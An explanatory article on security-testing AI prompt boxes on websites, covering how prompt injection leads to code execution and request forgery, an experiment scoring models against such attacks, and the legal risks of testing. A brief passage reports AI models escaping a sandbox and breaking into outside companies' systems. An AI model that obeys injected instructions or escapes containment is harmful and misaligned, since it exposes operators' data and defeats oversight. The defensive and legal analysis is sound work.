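# Security testing of AI prompt boxes on websites: probing for operating-system access, staying within the law, and disclosing what is found

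## How text typed into a web page can become a command on a server

A prompt box is a text field on a website that sends what a visitor types to a language model, a program that takes in text and generates a likely continuation piece by piece. Shops use prompt boxes to answer customers' questions, and software companies use them to let people search documents or draw charts without learning a query language. Some boxes only return text, but others are connected to software that acts on what the model writes by looking up orders, fetching web pages or running short programs on a server. Independent security researchers test whether a visitor can misuse this software to reach the server's operating system, and from there read its files or start programs. Running commands of your choice on someone else's computer over a network is called remote code execution (RCE).

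Prompt boxes have spread well beyond large technology companies. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) searched a public archive of web pages for 17 chatbot add-ons and found them on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. Many of the sites are small and loosely maintained. When the team checked 200 of them by hand, only 125 had a chatbot that answered, and 13 of the others had used up their OpenAI quota. The count omits the bigger commercial chat platforms and boxes that companies built themselves, so the real number of prompt boxes is higher.

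### One request, from browser to answer

A hypothetical online shop lets its suppliers log in to see how their goods are selling. The page has a box labelled "Ask about your sales data", where a supplier asks which of her products sold best in March.

1. Her browser sends the sentence to the shop's web application, the program on the shop's server that produces its pages.
2. The application puts together one long text for the model. It opens with the system prompt, the shop's standing instructions: answer only questions about sales, here are the columns of the sales table, write a Python program that computes the answer. The earlier messages of the conversation follow, and then the supplier's sentence.
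3. The application sends this text to the model, which usually runs on another company's computers.
4. The model returns text. Here it is a dozen lines of Python that pick out March, add up the sales of each product and sort the totals.
5. The application cuts the program out of the reply and hands it to a Python interpreter on the server, which runs it.
6. The result, a product name and a figure, goes back to the model for phrasing or straight onto the page.

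The request goes through code because language models are weak at arithmetic and a program gets the total right, as Park explains in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, a report for the security company Trend Micro. The model only produced text in step 4, and ordinary software ran that text as a program in step 5. Likewise, in a tool call, the model's output names a function and the values to run it with, and ordinary software then queries the database or fetches the page.

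The company responsible for each step varies from site to site. In some of the add-ons that Kaya and colleagues examined, the website's own server contacts the model's supplier. In others, the add-on's maker handles this traffic for all its customers, so a test may reach a machine that belongs to neither the website nor the model's supplier.

### Two conditions for remote code execution

Suppose the supplier now asks for a program that lists the files on the server. The system prompt instructs the model to stick to sales. If the model writes the program anyway, step 5 runs it with the permissions of the shop's application, which may include access to the password for a database with every supplier's figures. This is RCE, and it requires both that the visitor can influence what the model writes and that software executes it without adequate isolation. A prompt box whose model only returns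 prose lacks the second condition, and a nightly job that runs model-written code on inputs no outsider can touch lacks the first.

The example closely resembles PandasAI, an open-source Python library that lets people question their own data in plain language. The CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) describes how the library used a model to turn questions into Python or SQL, the standard language of databases, and then ran the result inside its own process. The library "implicitly trusted" the generated code. It limited which Python modules the code could load, among other defences, but researchers at the chip company NVIDIA got round them and could run any Python code. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2024-12366 (a CVE is a public reference number for a known vulnerability). The developers responded by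 adding a sandbox and a choice of security settings, one of which turns the protections off.

A sandbox is an isolated environment where code can run without reaching the rest of the system. The host is the machine and services outside the sandbox, which the operator wants to protect. Park describes two common designs. ChatGPT's data-analysis feature starts a container, a walled-off Linux environment with its own files and processes, whenever a conversation needs to run code or open an upload. Other products run the code in the user's browser, in a restricted format called WebAssembly, so it never touches the operator's server. Some companies sell such an environment as a feature, and a visitor who runs commands inside it is only doing what the product allows.

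Any judgement about a test therefore depends on the security boundary, the line an operator relies on to keep one party out of another's data or systems. The shop has at least two: one between the generated program and the host, which a sandbox enforces, and another between suppliers. If the shop copies the whole sales table into the sandbox, a supplier can read her competitors' figures without escaping it. Isolation can also fail in the parts around the sandbox. In June 2024, Park found that a malformed spreadsheet caused an error that the web service inside ChatGPT's container did not handle properly. The fault was patched that December.

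### Why the first condition is hard to remove

An operator cannot reliably stop the problem earlier by making the model follow the system prompt and ignore contrary requests, because in step 2 the shop's instructions and the supplier's sentence reach the model as one run of text, and nothing in the model separates the part with authority from the part that is only input. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, in which a visitor's input changes the meaning of a database query. SQL injection was a serious problem on the web for years, but it can be fully prevented because a database can receive the query and the visitor's values separately and will never treat a value as an instruction. Training and careful formatting make a language model more likely to favour the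 operator's instructions, but David C thinks a complete cure may never come, and describes the model as "inherently confusable".

Website software often makes a chatbot easier to manipulate. Eight of the 17 add-ons in the survey by Kaya and colleagues, in use on about 8,000 sites, kept the conversation history in the visitor's browser and sent it back with each message without checking whether it had been altered. A visitor could rewrite the history and insert messages that appeared to come from the site's operator. Forged histories made it three to eight times easier to get unintended behaviour, such as writing code, out of a customer service chatbot. Strict system prompts blocked most attempts to give the chatbot unrelated work. They were much less effective against attempts to make it call one of its own tools with values chosen by the attacker, which are more dangerous to a server.

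The attacker need not be the person typing, either. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to set out how someone can plant instructions in a web page, an email or a document that the model will later read on another user's behalf. In the shop, a customer could hide instructions in a product review that would take effect when the supplier asked for a summary of her reviews. Kaya and colleagues found that about 13 per cent of the online shops they sampled already fed their chatbots such third-party content.

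### Prompt injection, jailbreak and RCE

Reports of flaws in prompt boxes often run three terms together, and the confusion matters because companies treat the three very differently.

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it is in content the model reads. The injected text need not be offensive or technical. For example, a supplier who gets the sales box to write her a cover letter has carried out a harmless direct prompt injection.

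A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce content it is meant to refuse, whether or not any system is breached. If the supplier gets the sales box to explain how to make a poison, she has jailbroken the model, but the shop's server is as secure as before. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes jailbreaks as one kind of direct prompting attack in its taxonomy of attacks, so jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap. Kaya and colleagues distinguish the two by the number of parties involved. In a jailbreak, a user works against the company that built the model and its safeguards. Prompt injection also involves a third party, the application's developer, whose intentions the input overrides.

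RCE is a result, while both of the other terms describe methods. The supplier achieves it when her request causes a command to run on the shop's server. She could use prompt injection, but if the shop's system prompt tells the model to write whatever program the user wants, an ordinary request is enough without any injection. A reply that looks like a list of the server's files doesn't prove on its own that a command ran, because a language model can make up a plausible list.

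### Old flaws at the end of a new path

Running generated Python is the most direct of several routes from a prompt box into a server. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, August 2026) traces what happens when a model's output reaches the ordinary components of a web application. Its main finding is that the vulnerability usually already exists in one of those components, which does the damage when the model carries a visitor's influence to it.

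Many applications have a model translate a question into SQL and then run the query on a database. If the chatbot's database account is allowed to read every table, a visitor with no direct access to the database can ask in plain English for the complete list of users, and the model can produce a query that retrieves it. Model output can also reach the operating system's command line. Some tools build a command by inserting values from the model, and an unchecked value can contain an additional command. The security company Snyk documented this in a connector that coding assistants use to operate Amazon's cloud services. Hidden instructions in a project file could lead the assistant to add an attacker's command to a legitimate one.

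Web servers build pages from templates, which are texts with placeholders that a template engine fills in. Many engines also evaluate small expressions in the template. If an application passes the model's reply to the engine as a template, any expression in the reply runs, and in some engines an expression can start operating-system commands. A tool that fetches any web address it receives will also fetch addresses that only the server can reach, such as an internal administration page. This is called server-side request forgery. Finally, if the site displays the model's reply as raw web code, a script in the reply will run in a user's browser. A researcher demonstrated this on DeepSeek's chat site, where such a script could read the token that kept a user logged in.

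Of these five, the command line and the template lead directly to RCE on the server. Database injection sometimes does, and page display affects the browser instead. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian leave out the sales box's case, in which the model writes program code for an interpreter, because it falls outside the traditional web vulnerabilities they examine. They refer readers to an earlier study of it, LLMSmith. They derived three of their eight attack classes, including the web request, by analogy rather than from reported incidents.

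The flaw is old in that the weak component is familiar, but their own advice on defences implies that the textbook fix may not be enough. The classic remedy for SQL injection assumes that a programmer wrote the query and that only the values come from outside. When a model writes the entire query, the application also has to restrict what any query may do, for instance by giving the chatbot a read-only account. David C gives similar advice, telling designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and to limit those tools with conventional software.

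### The TicketOracle experiment

To see how much depends on the model, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a small, deliberately vulnerable web application that answers questions about concerts. Its model has one tool, which fetches a web address and returns the contents, and the software doesn't restrict which addresses it can fetch. An administration service on the same machine holds user records and can delete users and events. The service accepts connections only from that machine, so an outsider cannot reach it, but the chatbot's tool can.

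The experiment tested only server-side request forgery. In four direct scenarios, the attacker typed an internal address into the chat and tried to get the tool to fetch it. The goals were to find out whether a service was listening on a given port, to read user records, to change data, and to change data through a page that returns an empty reply, so that only a log shows the attack succeeded. In the fifth scenario, the attacker hid instructions in a concert review, and an innocent user asked about that concert. Each scenario was run ten times on each of seven models in April 2026. A second version of the application had a hardened system prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others.

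| Model | Port probe | Data leak | Data change | Blind change | Planted review | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
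| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Successful attacks out of ten. The first five columns of results are for the ordinary system prompt.*

The application was equally unsafe in every row, but the outcome ranged from total failure to total success. A tester who gets nowhere with a prompt box may have been stopped by a cautious model while the application behind it is still vulnerable, and that vulnerability will matter again if the operator switches to a cheaper model. Gemini 3 Pro let through every attempt at an ordinary data change but none at the blind version, though both do the same harm, so its refusals were a poor guide to how dangerous a request was.

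The hardened prompt stopped all the direct attacks on all seven models. With Llama, it failed completely against the planted review, and successful attacks rose from six to ten. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that hardening amplified the attack. That is doubtful, because for the hardened runs they also added a false notice to the review that the list of permitted addresses had grown. The results show more firmly that a sentence in a review overrode a list of permitted addresses written into a prompt. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that prompt rules are a guardrail and that the real boundary belongs in the application and the network. They recommend that the application build each address itself from a checked concert identifier and that the network block the chatbot's access to internal services.

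The scores are less precise than they look, because all ten attempts in a scenario took place in one conversation and the model received the earlier exchanges each time. A first success or refusal probably influenced the nine that followed, so ten out of ten is closer to one observation than to ten. With Claude Opus 4.6, the refusals shrank over the ten attempts from long explanations to almost single words.

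### The range of flaws on record

TicketOracle is an artificial application. The best sorted collection of flaws in software that people actually use is LiLCVE, which Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) compiled for *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* to study how such flaws arise and how hard they are to repair. They took the 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software, and gathered 2,888 vulnerability records from three public databases. Five researchers read the records to determine whether each attack had to pass through a language model, and they kept 116. In 75 of these, the software involved language models but the attack did not need one. For example, a flaw in the widely used Transformers library meant that loading a malicious model file could run an attacker's code before the model produced any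 text.

In the other 41, the attack had to pass through the model. In 20 of them, the software executed code or expressions that the model had written, as in the sales box. Seven involved database queries that the model generated, and seven more involved tools that it selected or supplied with values. Four came from displaying the model's output unsafely, and three from parsing it incorrectly. Twenty-one of the 41 were rated "critical", the top band of CVSS, the standard severity scale from 0 to 10.

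Generated code is thus the largest group among the recorded cases, which supports testers' focus on it. The figures cannot show how often live websites have the flaw, because they cover open-source components on a list drawn up by a platform that rewards serious findings. A website's exposure also depends on how its operator installed the component and what isolation surrounds it. As the 75 ordinary flaws show, a weakness that testers find behind a prompt box may have nothing to do with the prompt.

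Ma and colleagues also had AI coding agents try to repair the flaws, and one failure shows that a repair has to restrict what the database can do. In LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data, a generated query could make the database create files anywhere on the server. An agent's patch scanned queries for dangerous words, but it also rejected harmless queries that contained the word "attach", for instance in a column name. The developers had instead used the database's own permission system to forbid the action, whatever query the model wrote.

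## What the law says about testing without permission

Testing a live website for such flaws means sending requests to someone else's computer. The main US law on this is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking statute from 1986. It has no exemption for research, and *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes its application to attacks on AI as a "significant open question". If a person types into a prompt box that is open to them and gets back something its operator meant to withhold, lawyers disagree about whether that counts as unauthorized access.

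### The offences in the Act

The CFAA covers practically every computer on the internet. Its most important offence for prompt-box testing is intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining information. A person exceeds authorized access by entering a computer with permission and then obtaining or altering information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". The offence requires neither harm nor a bad motive, so reading a single unimportant file can be enough. Attempting the offence is also a crime, even if the attempt fails.

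A separate group of offences covers damage, which includes corrupting data or a program and making a system harder to use or reach. The table follows the Act's text in *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, which the US government publishes online at govinfo.

| Offence | What the person does | Harm required | Longest prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intentionally gains access without authorization, or exceeds authorized access | None | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
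| Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sends a program, information, code or command | Damage, caused intentionally | 1 year, or 10 with a listed harm |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally gains access without authorization | Damage, caused recklessly | 1 year, or 5 with a listed harm |
| Other damage, (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally gains access without authorization | Both damage and loss | 1 year |

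*Listed harms include losses of $5,000 in a year, physical injury and damage to ten or more computers. Intentional damage that seriously injures or kills someone carries longer terms.*

Obtaining information is an aggravated offence when done for "private financial gain", and a prosecutor could try to argue that this covers a tester who hoped for a reward. Asking for money can also be a crime in itself, because a different part of the Act prohibits extorting money by threatening to expose information taken without authorization.

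Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can also sue within two years if the case involves one of several listed harms. For a prompt box, the most likely harm is a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. "Loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage, so a company that hires consultants to investigate a harmless test may be able to claim the consultants' fees.

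### Van Buren and the gates

Courts used to disagree about whether breaking a rule on how to use a computer counted as exceeding authorized access. Many thought it did, and *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) recounts that this let website owners use an anti-hacking law against anyone who broke their terms of service.

The Supreme Court changed this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000, in what was actually an FBI sting. His login was valid, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Barrett, held that he had not violated the Act, because he had been entitled to use the database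 and his improper purpose did not matter.

Under this decision, a court makes a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" into whether a person can enter a computer system and particular areas within it, "such as files, folders, or databases". An employee who has access to Folder Y but not Folder X violates the Act by taking information from Folder X, but not by opening Folder Y for a forbidden reason. Barrett also said the government's broader reading would make criminals of millions of people, including anyone who used a false name on a site that required real ones. She said the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms such as corrupted files, which gives a tester some basis for disputing a company's claim for consultants' fees.

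In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court did not fully define a closed gate. In one footnote, it declined to decide whether only technical barriers count or whether contracts and policies can also close a gate. Another footnote connects authorization with authentication, which means checking a user's credentials. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, reads the decision as making the CFAA a law of trespass. Kerr, a law professor who had urged the Court to adopt a test based on technical barriers, distinguishes a real barrier from a "speed bump" that merely discourages people. He favours authentication as the dividing line but concedes that the answer can also depend on shared ideas about what invades another person's private space.

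### Three requests to a prompt box

Suppose a tester tells the chatbot on an online shop's public pages to ignore its rules, and it replies with a poem. Anyone can use the chatbot, and the tester has accessed nothing else. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) takes the view that researchers do not violate the CFAA if everything they access is public or covered by valid credentials issued to them. The shop's terms may forbid such prompts, which could give it a claim for breach of contract. Breaking those terms would be a weak basis for a hacking case, although the footnote on contracts leaves that possibility open. The tester's legal position is less secure if the reply contains the system prompt, which the operator meant to hide.

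Suppose the box runs Python in a sandbox and the tester gets it to list the files there. If the operator offers code execution as a feature, the gate to the sandbox is up, and listing its files is an ordinary use of it. The law is less clear if the operator wanted the box only to add up sales figures and wrote a system prompt telling the model to refuse anything else. On Kerr's approach, a court would have to decide whether the instruction the tester got round was a barrier or a speed bump. What the sandbox contains also matters, because opening a competitor's sales figures is much closer to taking information from a closed folder than listing file names is.

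Reading a file on the host is the most convincing proof of a vulnerability, but it also carries by far the most legal risk. A tester who breaks out of a sandbox gets past a technical barrier into a part of the system that is closed to visitors, which is a violation on almost any reading of Van Buren. Reading only one line, or choosing a harmless file, is no defence.

The sales box described earlier had no sandbox. Its tester could argue that there was no gate to bypass, since the shop's own software ran the program and the operating system supplied the file. That argument is risky because the lack of a barrier doesn't amount to permission. A website open to SQL injection has no effective barrier either, yet Kerr, who reads the Act narrowly, called SQL injection "unauthorized and illegal" in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016).

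### The argument that prompt injection can violate the Act

*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) is the most careful study of the question, written by three specialists in law and AI security. They argue that there is a "reasonable case" that prompt injection violates the CFAA, even when the person is testing in good faith. Their reasoning for attacks that only retrieve information is as follows.

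1. A model that people use over the internet runs on a computer the Act protects, and what it returns is information. Courts interpret both terms broadly, and merely seeing data probably counts as obtaining it.
2. A person accesses a computer intentionally if doing so was their "conscious objective". Courts generally do not require an intention to cause harm as well.
3. Good motives are therefore no defence. A researcher who bypasses a login to test a model commits the offence unless the owner agreed to the test.
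4. Someone who may use the prompt box does have authorization, but exceeds it by obtaining information from an area of the system that is off limits.
5. The system prompt and the underlying model may be separate areas from the box in which the user types.
6. A user who extracts hidden instructions or private training data with a crafted prompt has then used access to one area to obtain information from another, and so has exceeded authorized access.

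The legal question depends mostly on whether a language model has separate areas. Barrett's examples came from ordinary office computers, and Albert and colleagues find two versions of her test in the opinion. In some passages, a person exceeds authorized access by "entering" a part of the computer that is closed to them. Under that version, the user of a prompt box has not entered any closed part. Albert and colleagues compare this user to a thief who talks through a closed door and fools someone inside into revealing a secret, which may be wrong but is not trespass. In other passages, it is enough to obtain information located in an area that is off limits, however the person gets it. A court could convict if it adopted this version and accepted that a content filter or a line in a system prompt can put information off limits.

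They suggest that treating a language model as one large database with no separate areas would widen liability. By their own reasoning it should narrow it, because a user with access to the whole database would have no closed area left to reach. Their mistake shows that a test about folders is hard to apply to a system that generates text.

The analysis is easier for the host file. An operating system has files and folders in the ordinary sense, with permissions that determine who can open them, so nobody has to decide what counts as an area inside a language model. Most of the doubt that Albert and colleagues describe concerns secrets held by the model or its application, so it does little to help a tester who reads files through a program the model wrote.

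### When a prompt causes damage

The offence of intentional damage does not depend on whether a model has areas or whether the tester had permission to use it. A prompt plausibly counts as a "command", which one court defined as something sent to a computer to make it do something. But Albert and colleagues report that courts generally do not treat a leak of confidential information as damage, so a prompt that only reveals data is unlikely to meet the definition of this offence.

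Disruption, however, can count as damage under the Act even if it is temporary. In *Pulte Homes*, a federal appeals court found that a union had caused damage when its supporters sent so many calls and emails that a company struggled to use its phones and email. A tester could similarly disrupt a service for other customers by deliberately making a sandbox run an endless program, or by planting lasting instructions in a model's memory that change its answers to other people. The offence requires intent to cause the damage, which protects a tester who slows a service by accident but not one who does so deliberately to show that it can be done.

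The offence in (a)(5)(C) requires both damage and loss, so a tester who gets in without authorization is not liable under it for the company's response costs alone. Albert and colleagues suggest the tester could be, because they read the offence as requiring damage or loss. The tester may still have to pay those costs, because they can support a civil suit based on obtaining information.

### Narrower readings and possible defences

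The Act is harder to apply to indirect prompt injection. The user who asks the model to read the planted text has no unlawful intention, and the attacker never interacts with the system directly. A prosecutor could argue that the user was the attacker's unwitting tool, but Albert and colleagues call this theory novel and say a court might reject it. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, published in Cornell Policy Review, describes this as a gap in the law because only the model goes through the access checks, and its credentials are valid.

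A tester might also have a defence under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts treat source code as protected expression to some degree, and a sentence in English looks even more like speech. In 2008, Boston's transit authority tried to stop three students from giving a conference talk on how to ride its trains for free, arguing that the talk would transmit information that damaged its computers. The judge doubted that giving a talk was the kind of transmission the Act covers, but the case settled without a written opinion. A tester could similarly argue that punishing people for typing "ignore your instructions" restricts too much speech. But courts give less protection to instructions that a machine carries out mechanically. A prompt that starts a program on a server works as an instruction whatever language it is in, so this defence suits a jailbreak better than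 RCE.

### Kilovaty's stronger claim

Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that existing law covers prompt injection. He describes the restrictions on what a model may produce as "hard-coded" and reads *Van Buren* as making such technical restrictions decisive. On this reading, a user who deliberately gets round them gains access without authorization, and obtains information even if the model composed it on the spot. He adds that the wording of the prompt can prove intent. In one of his examples, researchers added a string of odd symbols to a request, and a model that had refused to write a post encouraging drunk driving then wrote one.

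Kilovaty's argument is weak for jailbreaks, which make up most of his examples. A chatbot's restrictions usually come from its training and system prompt, not from code that blocks access to an area. A separate filter on the model's output is closer to a technical barrier, but a user who gets past it to obtain a post about drunk driving has not entered anyone's files. Kilovaty accepts that it is hard to tell a real barrier from a speed bump in an AI system, and suggests that the law may need to consider how dangerous the generated content is. That would be a new rule rather than an application of Van Buren. His longer article, *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), proposes that prosecutors concentrate on a limited set of harmful cases.

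He also compares prompt injection with SQL injection and relies on Kerr's view that SQL injection is illegal. The comparison holds only for some attacks. If a prompt leads a model to write a query that returns every customer's details, the visitor gets the same records that SQL injection could have extracted, by almost the same route, and it is hard to see why the law should treat the two differently. If the prompt only produces a rude poem, the visitor obtains no protected records, and the comparison has little to support it. Kerr's statement was about SQL injection, so it cannot settle whether a sentence in a system prompt is a gate.

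### Lawsuits without an answer

A series of lawsuits in 2025 looked likely to test these arguments. In February, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions, sued a competitor called Pathway Medical. OpenEvidence accused Pathway of using stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injection attacks to obtain trade secrets, in breach of the CFAA, copyright law and contract. Pathway replied with a *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025). In June, OpenEvidence brought similar cases against two more companies, Doximity and Veracity Health.

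None of the three cases ended in a judgment that testers can rely on. OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway after Doximity bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It then settled with Veracity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). The dispute with Doximity lasted another year before the companies settled, as Hughes reported in October 2026 in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*. In August 2026, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, wrote in *AI Gone Rogue* that no court had yet ruled on how the CFAA applies to frontier AI models.

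These were disputes between competitors, and using stolen credentials would be a conventional CFAA violation even without prompt injection. They matter to independent testers because they show that a company will describe prompt injection as hacking when that helps its case. OpenAI made a similar claim in 2024, when it told a court that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts to gather evidence for a copyright suit.

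### What federal prosecutors have promised

In May 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use what they learn primarily to make that kind of system, or its users, safer. Finding flaws to extort the owner does not qualify, even if the person calls it research.

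Under the same policy, breaking a website's terms of service is not enough for a federal charge. Prosecutors should concentrate on people who had no authorization at all, or who knew that part of a computer was closed to them and entered it anyway. They must consult the department's computer crime specialists before charging anyone under the Act. A tester who reads one harmless file on a host and reports it at once might violate the statute and still fall within the policy. Copying a customer table to make the report more impressive would be hard to reconcile with a duty to avoid harm.

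The policy restricts only federal prosecutors, and only for CFAA charges. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* explains that it "has no effect on civil CFAA" claims, so a company can still sue. States also have their own computer crime laws, and state prosecutors do not answer to the Department of Justice. In a private suit, California's law requires largely the same proof as the CFAA. Albert and colleagues add that the department could change its policy "tomorrow".

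There is no public sign that it has done so. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) notes that the policy is part of the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for its prosecutors. The 2022 press release has moved to an archive with a warning that its contents may be outdated, but this is routine for old announcements and does not repeal the policy. A tester should still check the current manual before relying on the policy.

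### Executive Order 14409 and tests that use AI

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which is mostly about government cybersecurity and advanced AI models. Section 4 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA and related statutes against anyone who "utilizes AI" to illegally break into or damage a computer. This includes using AI agents to take data unlawfully for a later criminal or unlawful purpose. The instruction has no end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

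An executive order cannot create a new crime, and this one applies only where the access is already illegal. It leaves the 2022 policy on good-faith research in place but contains no exception for researchers, and its wording could easily cover tests of prompt boxes. Many testers now use AI agents to find flaws, and even one who types every word by hand could be said to use AI, since the website's own model writes the program that reaches the server. The order makes prosecutors more likely to take an interest in such a case, but it does not clarify whether the tester broke the law.

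Agents add another danger because they can do things their users did not plan. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, taking about 17,000 actions in less than two days. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during security tests. Cohen and colleagues argue that running a capable model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside could count as reckless. They cite a 1991 ruling in which an appeals court upheld the CFAA conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university and government computers. The court upheld it even though the program did its damage without further direction from him.

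The wording of the reckless damage offence is an obstacle to their theory because it requires that someone intentionally gained access without authorization. A company that believed its sandbox was closed can deny having intended any access. An independent tester who points an agent at a stranger's website has a much weaker excuse. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their safety decisions before a test begins, and a written plan limiting what the agent may do would help a lone tester for the same reason.

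### Copyright law

Researchers who bypass restrictions on software worry about a second federal law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office, and one of these covers good-faith security research.

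In the 2024 round, researchers asked for another exemption, to study bias and other faults in generative AI, and the Librarian refused it. The Copyright Office found that the obstacles they described came mainly from AI companies' control over their own platforms, such as the power to close a researcher's account, and that an exemption from section 1201 would not remove those obstacles. It also found that common prompting techniques do not by themselves breach the section, so someone who only types prompts had little need for the exemption.

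A later decision, issued by a federal judge in New York in December 2025, is consistent with this. The judge dismissed part of a publisher's case against OpenAI and, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025), was not persuaded that written instructions telling bots to stay away from a website were a technical measure controlling access. A system prompt is also a set of written instructions to a machine, so a defendant could make a similar argument about it. That argument would not cover breaking encryption or getting past a password check on a server. A tester who is safe under section 1201 can still face a claim under the CFAA or a contract.

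### Britain, Belgium and Portugal

Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence by making a computer perform any function with the intention of gaining access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. Typing a request into a prompt box makes a computer perform a function, so the case would depend on what the tester was trying to reach and whether they knew they weren't authorized to access it. The offence requires no damage, as in the United States, and the Act has no general defence for security research.

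The British government promised in May 2026 to reform the Act. Press reports described a narrow defence for researchers, consistent with security minister Dan Jarvis's statement in December 2025 that any protection would depend on safeguards. The defence protects no one until it is in force, and testers would then have to meet its exact conditions.

Belgium's cybersecurity law of April 2024 already protects researchers who act without intent to defraud or cause harm and do only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm the flaw. To be protected, they must also send a first notice to the organization and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours, send a full report within 72 hours, and publish nothing without the centre's agreement.

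Portugal followed in December 2025 with Decree-Law 125/2025, which added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law. The exemption excludes service disruption, phishing and password theft, and researchers must delete any data they obtained no later than ten days after the vulnerability is fixed. They may not seek financial benefit beyond their normal professional pay, which could be a problem for someone who tests in the hope of a bounty.

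Both laws give researchers a protection that courts have to apply, which the American charging policy does not. They also require more in return, especially speed and secrecy. Neither can prevent a prosecution abroad. A prompt box on a Belgian website may pass its requests to a chatbot supplier in another country and a model in a third. The CFAA can also apply to computers outside the United States if their use affects American commerce.

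### How legal risk changes research

The best recent evidence on how researchers respond to these laws comes from *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026). It draws on interviews in the United States and Britain with dozens of computer science researchers, and with lawyers and other professionals who had together helped thousands. Some researchers had abandoned projects or avoided whole subjects. Others had found vulnerabilities and kept quiet about them for fear of the consequences. One of these said a stranger had offered a large sum for a private collection of unreported flaws, which the researcher declined after some thought. Another participant had spent many months in jail.

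The interviews show that such things happen, but not how often. The team did not try to produce comparable figures, and people with a bad legal experience may have been more willing to talk. The findings are also about computer science research in general, so they do not show how many prompt box flaws go unreported. Still, the public is worse off when a researcher finds a flaw and hides it from the website's owner than when the researcher reports it or never tests, because the website remains vulnerable and someone may steal or buy the details.

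Some researchers avoid legal trouble by limiting what they test. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a comparison of how Chile and other countries handle reports of security flaws, used only what "an ordinary visitor could observe" and stayed within Chile's computer crime law. That limit is sensible for a survey of public web pages, but it would rule out testing whether a prompt box runs commands, since ordinary visitors never try that.

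Legal threats can do harm even when they have little basis in law. Participants in a study by Pisaniello and colleagues said that answering a threat is expensive and disruptive, even if the company never goes to court. A letter from the researcher's own lawyer sometimes ended the matter. Participants warned that a university's lawyers work for the university, and more participants described bad experiences with those lawyers than good ones. They recommended getting legal advice before starting a risky project and collecting as little data as possible.

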